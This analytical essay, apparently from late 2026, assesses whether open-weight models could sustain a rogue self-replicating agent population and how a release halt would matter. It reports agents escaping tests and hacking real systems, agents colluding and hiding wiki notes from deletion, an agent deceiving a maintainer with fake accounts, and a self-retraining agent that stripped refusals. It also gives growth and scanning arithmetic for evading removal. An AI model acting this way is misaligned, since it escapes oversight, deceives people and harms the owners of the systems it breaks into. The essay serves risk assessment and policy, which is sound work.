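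If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, they should match the hacking ability of the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and May 2027. The research model was about the same size as Sol but was trained differently. Somebody with enough computing power could also train an open-weight model for persistence, though probably not as well as OpenAI did.

The lack of safeguards carries over completely, since anyone with the weights can remove them.

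Agents in a rogue population may also cooperate as these agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents with little time left ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the rest. Copies in a rogue population would have similar reasons to share work. But OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate, and most open-weight models may be worse at it.

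OpenAI's agents could spend days on an attack because their developer was paying for the hardware. An open-weight population would first have to rent or steal enough GPUs to run on, and the evidence on earnings and break-ins leaves that step more in doubt than any other.

OpenAI could stop the agents permanently because it held the only copies of the weights, but no one holds the only copies of an open model's weights.

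Open weights also helped the defenders. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, Hugging Face analysed the attack with the open-weight GLM-5.2 after guardrails on American frontier models hindered its work.

### Other escapes in 2026

Several more incidents became public within weeks. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that all the cases reported by early August happened during tests of hacking ability, and that only the Hugging Face attack involved a break-out. In the others, the agents already had internet access.

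Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). One model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Another realised partway through that it was in a cloud account unrelated to its exercise, and stopped. There is no sign in these incidents that the models tried to remain on the systems they had entered.

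In the case of the model that stopped, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before it found and broke into one company's application, which gives a rare real-world figure for how much scanning a break-in takes. If that rate is typical, a copy with a 10% daily chance of losing its machine would have to scan about 900 targets a day, on average, to replace it. If only 1% of the machines it broke into could run its model, it would have to scan 90,000 a day, or about one a second. Software can scan that fast, although defenders would probably notice. One success is a very weak basis for a rate, and Claude used only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords.

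In an incident at AISI, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts based on real people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. When a bystander objected, the agent denied the charge and used a second account to support itself. An agent that can do this can probably sign up for other services with light checks, but the incident doesn't show that it could pass a bank's identity check.

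The longest-running case took place on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from a group of researchers working with the Nightingale Collective, describes about 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to share answers to timed research questions. They posted on 26 of 30 days. When the site's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ so that it would be deleted later.

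The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few in early July. The researchers believe OpenAI intervened, because visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI had first appeared on 21 June. The agents had protected their notes with some ingenuity, but they had no computers of their own to move to.

Only one reported case may have involved open-weight models. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, writes that a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". That phrase could mean agents running on open-weight models, or a free harness connected to a closed model. The agents could also have been tools used by criminals, and Furze does not count the case as a rogue AI.

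### Agents that pay their own bills

Some people have set out to build agents that pay their own running costs. The best-known project is Automaton, a free template from Conway, which the entrepreneur Sigil Wen started. As Bankless explains, each agent has a digital wallet, checks its balance regularly, cuts back when money runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. The related Conway Cloud is meant to let agents buy computing power without a human opening an account or approving the purchase.

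TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February interview in which Wen described thousands of agents already running, competing to make money from prediction markets and online software, and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This is close to the rented-compute formula in practice. It is good evidence that agents can spend money, but data on their earnings would be needed to show that any of them could last.

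Accounts of individual agents are less impressive. In *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, an agent that publishes as samiopenlife reports a budget of $30 a day. Somebody must have supplied nearly all of that money, because the agent earned about 63 cents a day and would have needed 47 times as much to cover its costs. It tried five ways of earning money, and all of them failed within 40 days. One platform suspended its account without giving a reason, another limited how often it could post, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made.

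Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent* describes a similar case on Conway Cloud, where an agent had about $7.61 in credits left after more than 230 hours. On another platform, build or die, an agent called paid-apijj was living off a deposit and had less than a day's money left after waking up only six times (build or die, *paid-apijj*).

| Agent | Who started it | Who keeps the machines running | Who pays | Model |
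|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton agents | People using Conway's template | Conway Cloud, for agents that rent there | Whoever first fills the wallet, then any customers | Varies |
| Fortune Cat | Not established | Conway Cloud | Its wallet; source of the first funds not established | Not established |
| samiopenlife | Not established | Not established | A $30 daily budget, almost none of it earned | Not established |
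| paid-apijj | A user of build or die | build or die | A deposit | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) |

These reports come from the agents themselves or from people promoting the projects, and nobody has audited them. However, a promoter is unlikely to exaggerate how badly an agent was doing. None of the three individual agents has shown that it can cover its costs with its earnings, and none is known to store its own weights. The two with known hosts also depend on platforms built for such agents, and those platforms could close their accounts.

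They do show how ordinary websites treat an agent over several weeks, which the business tests did not. Closed accounts and a lack of customers hindered samiopenlife much more than any difficulty in keeping a program running did. A more capable model might find better work, but it would still need a platform that let it sell.

### Agents that spread by copying their instructions

*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes how prompt copying could work with OpenClaw, a popular free harness. A few text files of about 50 kilobytes define an OpenClaw agent's character, aims and habits. Those files are about a millionth the size of the compressed weights of a 120-billion-parameter model.

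In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, transfers its text files and starts the new agent. Alice started the first agent, she pays for both through her account, and both send their questions to a company's model. Problems start if Alice stops monitoring them, or if the second agent moves somewhere she cannot switch it off.

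Some hosts offer small servers for free, so the new agent may have to pay only for the model. Kimchi lists the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash at 28 cents per million output tokens, so samiopenlife's 63 cents a day would buy more than two million. The agent would also have to pay for the text it read, and an agent running on a cheaper model might earn less than 63 cents. But an agent whose only aim is to persist could stay fairly inactive and survive on very little.

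*Personality self-replicators* also discusses ways to stop such agents. Hosts could shut down their servers, model companies could refuse to serve them, payment companies could freeze their money, and security researchers could use flaws in the harness against them. When the post appeared in March 2026, only the most advanced models could run an agent for long, which gave a few companies a lot of control. The post predicted that open models would weaken that control. By October, GLM-5.2 could direct a worm through a whole test network, so the companies' control has probably begun to weaken.

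An incomplete clean-up could make the problem worse. Small changes to the agents' text files produce variants, and those that spread best become the most common. If hosts removed only the agents that were easy to find, the ones left would be good at hiding. The post cites Emotet, a malicious program that police forces from eight countries took down in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year.

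A self-sustaining AI agent population is so far a forecast. The post says the threat has yet to arrive and calls for tests of whether agents can keep themselves running for a week. It also says that Moltbunker, a project that promised agents hosting beyond anyone's control, is probably a cryptocurrency scam. The Toronto worm spread mostly by copying its harness, but on a closed network researchers had built for it.

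### Why there is no known case

Four explanations could account for the absence of a known population, and each predicts different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What people have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are unable to do it | Attempts that keep failing at the same step, even with human help | Open-weight agents that copy themselves in tests, but none that earns its keep |
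| Nobody has tried | Capable models, but no abandoned copies or suspicious servers | No documented launch of an agent carrying its own open weights |
| Attempts fail quickly | Many short-lived agents, closed accounts and empty wallets | Several public agents in this condition, at least one on a closed model |
| Nobody has noticed | Old activity that comes to light months later | A wiki used for a month before the public knew, and hacked organisations that had noticed nothing |

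Agents meant to support themselves on their earnings most likely fail quickly. People have tried to build them, and the agents with public accounts are short of money. Better models could change this, because the agents fail for lack of customers, not because the idea is impossible.

The evidence does not show whether agents that carry their own weights are unable to sustain themselves or have just not been tried enough. If ten serious, independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100 failures, it could be no higher than about 3%. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been. Wen's thousands of agents do not count as independent attempts, because they share a template and would tend to fail for the same reasons.

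There has also been little time for such a population to appear, because models that could plausibly manage most of the steps have been public for only months. Air and colleagues published their chain of break-ins by an open-weight model in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out in June. Criminals who want money have simpler options than setting a population free, which would mean giving up both control and profits. They can run agents on their own machines and keep the proceeds.

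AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no cases in its tests of models trying to replicate without being told to. This fits the escapes of 2026, in which agents broke rules to finish their assigned tasks rather than to survive. Such rule-breaking is common. Axios reports that every model in a later AISI study sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. But the 2025 finding predates the models involved in the escapes, and it is little evidence of what an agent would do if its owner told it to multiply.

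A small population could well exist without anyone knowing. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic called. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 27 June, but staff traced it to a test and let it continue. Hugging Face announced the July attack before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. Even with full access to the message board, METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time to work out what had happened. These cases support Verma's argument that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

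A large population would be much easier to detect. In the rented-compute example, a population growing by 9% a day goes from one copy to about 1,000 in 80 days and a million in 160. Long before that, cloud companies would see unpaid bills and fraud complaints, and GPU owners would find somebody else's work running on their machines. An undetected population would therefore have to be young, barely growing or deliberately small. The lack of a known case is fairly strong evidence against tens of thousands of rogue copies, but very weak evidence against a few dozen.

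Cloud companies and model hosts probably already have records that could narrow this down. They could count the accounts they closed for running agents that copied themselves, and report how long each account lasted and whether its owner was still in charge. Many short-lived accounts would suggest that such agents fail quickly, while almost no closed accounts would suggest that few people had tried to run them. The lifetimes would also give the first real estimate of d, the daily chance that a copy loses its machine.

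## What a halt to new releases would change

Nobody has found a self-sustaining population, but the models to support one may already be public. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the models already released would remain available, because nobody can recall them. If they are good enough to support a population, a halt could not prevent one, and whether it would cap the population's growth depends on which kind of growth is meant.

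### Growth in numbers and in ability

An agent population can grow by adding copies or by making each copy more capable. Money, machines and the removal of copies limit how many there are, and a halt to new releases would not directly change any of these. In the rented-compute example, $1 million of work a day supports about 24,000 copies with or without a halt.

Each copy can be only as capable as the best available weights allow, and a halt to new releases would directly affect only that limit. Without a halt, a population could upgrade, because an agent that can install one open-weight model can probably install the next. In Anestrand's scenario, the leaked Agent-2 soon replaces most of the older rogue AIs.

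A better model also makes the population grow faster, because more of its attempts to break into machines succeed. Excluding refusals, Palisade measured success rates of 19% for Qwen3.5-122B and 33% for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. If each copy finds one suitable target a day and has a 10% daily chance of losing its machine, the population doubles every eight days at the 19% rate and in a little over three days at the 33% rate. A halt to new releases could therefore slow the growth of a population it could not prevent, but it would not cap the population's size.

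### Sufficient, just short or far short

The effect of a halt depends on how close the already-released models are to a replacement number (R) of 1. The table uses Palisade's two success rates and a 10% daily loss. The numbers of targets are invented.

| Fixed stock | Suitable targets found per day | R at 19% success | R at 33% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already sufficient | 1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Just short | 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
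| Far short | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

If the open-weight models already released are sufficient, a self-sustaining agent population only needs someone to launch it. A halt to new releases would deny that population upgrades, but shutting it down would be up to cloud companies, the owners of the machines it runs on, and the police.

If already-released models fall just short of sustaining an agent population, one ordinary model release could take R past 1. A halt may matter most in this case, because the release cannot be undone. A government that acted a month after it could no longer prevent the population, only fight it.

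If the models already released fall far short of what a self-sustaining agent population needs, the next release makes no practical difference. Governments could wait and impose the same halt later, though they might need the time to negotiate it.

Nobody knows whether R is just short of the threshold of 1 or far short of it. Populations with an R of 0.76 and 0.10 would both die out, probably without making the news, but they would differ in size. A founder and all its descendants add up to 1/(1 − R) copies on average, which is about four when R is 0.76 and 1.1 when it is 0.10. Cloud companies that kept finding small groups of related copies would therefore have reason to think R was close to the threshold.

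### Better results from the same weights

After a halt, people could still improve the models already released by training their weights further. *Ornith-1.0* (Willison, 2026) describes a family of coding models that DeepReinforce built on Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. DeepReinforce reports that these models have the best coding scores among open models of similar size. A strict halt would forbid publishing such a model, but it could hardly stop someone from training one in private.

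Improving the harness is even easier. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, an agent with basic coding tools edited its own code and raised its score on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified problems from 17% to 53%. It started from a low score, so part of the gain was probably catching up with harnesses that programmers had already built. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* lists anyone's ability to develop a harness for open weights as an advantage, but people who want to launch a rogue population have that ability too.

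Improving the harness and retraining the model also work together. *SIA-W*, a system that improves its harness first and then retrains its model on feedback from the task, scored 16 percentage points higher on a legal benchmark than improving the harness alone did. A population would quickly get the feedback this training needs on whether a new copy answers, but it might wait weeks to learn whether a new way of avoiding removal worked.

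Cheaper hardware would raise R without any change to the software. In the rented-compute example, an agent that earns $40 a day and pays $36 for its machine has an R of 0.8. If the rent fell by a quarter, to $27, R would rise to 2.6. Higher rents would lower R.

### An agent that retrained its own model

An AI agent can do the retraining instead of people. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes an experiment in which one instance of an open-weight model ran a coding agent and another instance of the same model ran an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented, and at first it got every test question wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system work, without mentioning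 training.

The agent decided that the shared model was the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. That version then ran both the application and any future instance of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

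This is good evidence that an agent on an already-public model can change its own weights without being asked, but much weaker evidence that a population could keep getting better at surviving, because Kelp is one narrow skill with a ready-made test, and Irregular supplied the training tools and a way to deploy the result. Training also usually takes more memory than running a model, so a copy that barely fits on its machine would need a bigger machine to train itself.

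Retraining also had side effects. Irregular showed that an updated model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later, and that retraining could remove a learned refusal. Everything that used the shared model inherited these changes. A rogue population might accidentally lose its remaining refusals this way. It might also lose a skill it needed or its inclination to multiply, and the update would spread that damage to every copy that installed it.

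### Whether copies could evolve

A large population might also improve by natural selection, without any agent planning it. Hintze (2026) tested this in November in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Evolution requires heritable differences between copies. An agent that copies its weights file exactly produces none, so selection cannot favor one copy's weights over another's.

Hintze built tiny models that copy themselves imperfectly. Each one writes out a text, its "genome", which is a program for training a new model on that same text. The model picks each character partly at random, so it makes occasional mistakes, and later generations inherit those that don't break the program. Hintze let 100 of these models compete for a fixed amount of computing power. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% because two mutations spread through the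 whole population.

In another test, the genome also carried a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. One lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one GPU.

These models had at most about 1.2 million weights, a hundred-thousandth as many as a 120-billion-weight model. Results were much worse when Hintze had models copy their weights directly with small random changes, which is closer to what a rogue population would do. In 400 populations that ran for up to 5,000 generations, the average score on the same game rose from 50% to no more than 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because the changes broke the copying program. Twelve others lost the ability to mutate and then made only perfect copies.

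Hintze also had a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, train a new model from scratch on its own output. After about two days on an H200, the new model's benchmark scores showed only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution, but warns that someone could already breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security flaw. Two public models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, wrote a working genome.

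The study suggests that a population of large models is unlikely to improve through random changes to its weights. It leaves open a method that Hintze discusses but did not test, in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy on a collection of text that it inherits and alters. Irregular's agent once did something similar, but without inherited text. Selection could also act on the text files that copies pass on, as it could with OpenClaw agents.

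### How a fixed stock could lose ground

People and agents keep improving what they can do with old weights, but a model's knowledge of software and identity checks goes out of date as owners patch the software and cloud companies tighten the checks.

A modest rate of repair could end a population that a fixed stock of models was sufficient to sustain at first. If copies on stolen machines start with an R of 1.2, 10% lose their machine each day, and the supply of suitable targets shrinks by 3% a month, R falls to 1 after about six months. The population grows about sixfold in that time and then starts to shrink.

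New software brings new flaws, but an agent can read about them, so outdated knowledge is less of a handicap than it sounds. The Toronto worm often exploited flaws newer than its model by using published descriptions of them. Outdated knowledge would be a greater handicap where nobody publishes the details, as with a payment company's fraud checks.

Defenders with newer models are probably the most serious threat to an agent population running on old ones. They could find flaws before the agents do and recognise the agents' accounts sooner. Lawful businesses with newer models would also take more of the agents' customers. How much a halt would change this depends on what exactly stops.

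| What stops | Models a rogue population can use | Models defenders can use |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases only | Fixed, apart from retraining | Keep improving |
| Development at the closed frontier only | Keep improving until they catch up, perhaps for 4 to 10 months | Nearly fixed |
| Both | Fixed, apart from retraining | Nearly fixed |

Stopping only open-weight releases gives defenders the largest advantage, provided they can use the closed models. Those models' guardrails can interfere with defensive work, as Hugging Face found in July.

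Invented rates can illustrate how these forces might combine in the just-short case. Suppose new releases raise R by 5% a month, better harnesses, retraining and cheaper hardware together raise it by 2%, and stronger defences lower it by 1%. R then goes from 0.76 to 1 in about five months without a halt and about 28 months with one. If defences instead lower R by 3% a month, it reaches 1 in about seven months without a halt and never with one. A halt would therefore help much more if defenders used the time to strengthen defences quickly.

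### Limits before a threshold

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, he writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models, and critics had accused it of trying to protect its business. In September, Anthropic published a report arguing that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

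Testing suits the case where existing models fall just short, since in principle it would block the release that crosses the threshold and allow harmless ones. But the tests would have to cover replication, which is not on Amodei's list, as well as earning money and surviving removal. They would also need a generous safety margin, because better harnesses and further training could make a model more capable after its release.

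Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This would at least require developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it. They found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to stop frontier development rather than open-weight releases, and points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that would pause advanced AI development. The post argues that current open-weight models are too weak to start improving themselves recursively, and that companies behind the frontier lack the computing power to make them do it. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument is reasonable for runaway self-improvement,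 but a self-sustaining population only has to replace its losses, and open-weight models would get better at that while they caught up with a paused frontier.

### Marginal risk and the case for openness

The best-known defence of open weights is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the debut of the Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and that Google and OpenAI signed it but Anthropic did not.

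The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that its developer would miss. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for openness.

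Anthropic accepts much of this but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main example is biology, where making a virus could be quick and defending against it could take years. Defenders are better placed against rogue agents, because they can quickly fix a flaw or close an account once they know about it. They can also already use every open model released so far, so a halt would take away only future ones. That would be a real loss for organisations that cannot send their data to a closed model's developer.

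Another defence of new releases rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already there. Whether this defence works depends on how close the models already released are to being sufficient. If they are already sufficient, or far short of it, one more model makes little difference to whether a population can exist, though in the first case it may make the population more capable. If they are just short, the next release could add nearly all the risk.

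Marginal reasoning can also fail when several developers use it separately. If four releases each raise R by 8%, together they raise it from 0.76 to 1.03, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

### Whether a halt would bind everyone

A halt works only if it covers the developers who publish the best models. The Atlantic Council notes that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. A purely American halt would therefore barely slow the growth in the number of open-weight models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China's progress.

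China has commercial reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away the weights and make money from the products around them, which leaves customers dependent. In July, President Xi Jinping publicly urged other countries to embrace open-source AI.

China's position is less settled than that suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two aims. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Such restrictions could do more than any American law to keep the stock of open-weight models from growing.

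The United States also adopted an export rule with provisions on model weights, but told officials in May 2025 not to enforce it, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei favours restricting chips, which would make it harder for China to train powerful new models but would not affect weights that are already public.

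Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should compete by developing safer open-weight models. That could improve safety for the many businesses that use whichever good model is available. It would not help much against someone who wants to launch a rogue AI population, because that person can choose the least safe model that has been released.

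Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest. China might cooperate on rogue agents for the same reason, since they would take over Chinese machines as readily as American ones. But even a nearly global agreement could fail, because an agent population can use the best model that anyone publishes, and one capable developer outside the agreement would be enough to keep new open-weight models coming.

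### Replication in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic gave replication a smaller role in its rules even as open-weight models improved. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

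Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains in its list of changes that the company adopted the original threshold to have some trigger in place while it learned more about the threats. The company later decided that the abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the next level of safeguards. The policy sets the checkpoint at a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and describes these as possible precursors to replication. The company's concerns include systems that could earn money and use it to run copies that are hard to shut down.

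A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the change unsettling and complained, a little harshly, that the company had not explained its reasoning. The list of changes does give a reason, but it is mostly a conclusion and leaves out what Anthropic had learned about the threat. The best open-weight models may well have reached the checkpoint by now, because GLM-5.2's time horizon is probably more than 2 hours 42 minutes.

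Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no threshold for replication. Two of its four thresholds cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The misaligned AI threshold is the closest to replication, but it concerns sabotage by systems that people rely on and have given access to sensitive assets.

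The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, but its board and an oversight trust must then approve the risk report, and it must explain how its models compare with competitors'.

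Dropping the replication threshold matters less for Anthropic than it would for a developer that publishes its weights. A copy of Claude would first have to get its weights out of a guarded company, and Anthropic can shut down the copies it runs. Open-weight models have neither protection, so a replication threshold would be most useful in the safety policies of the developers that release them.
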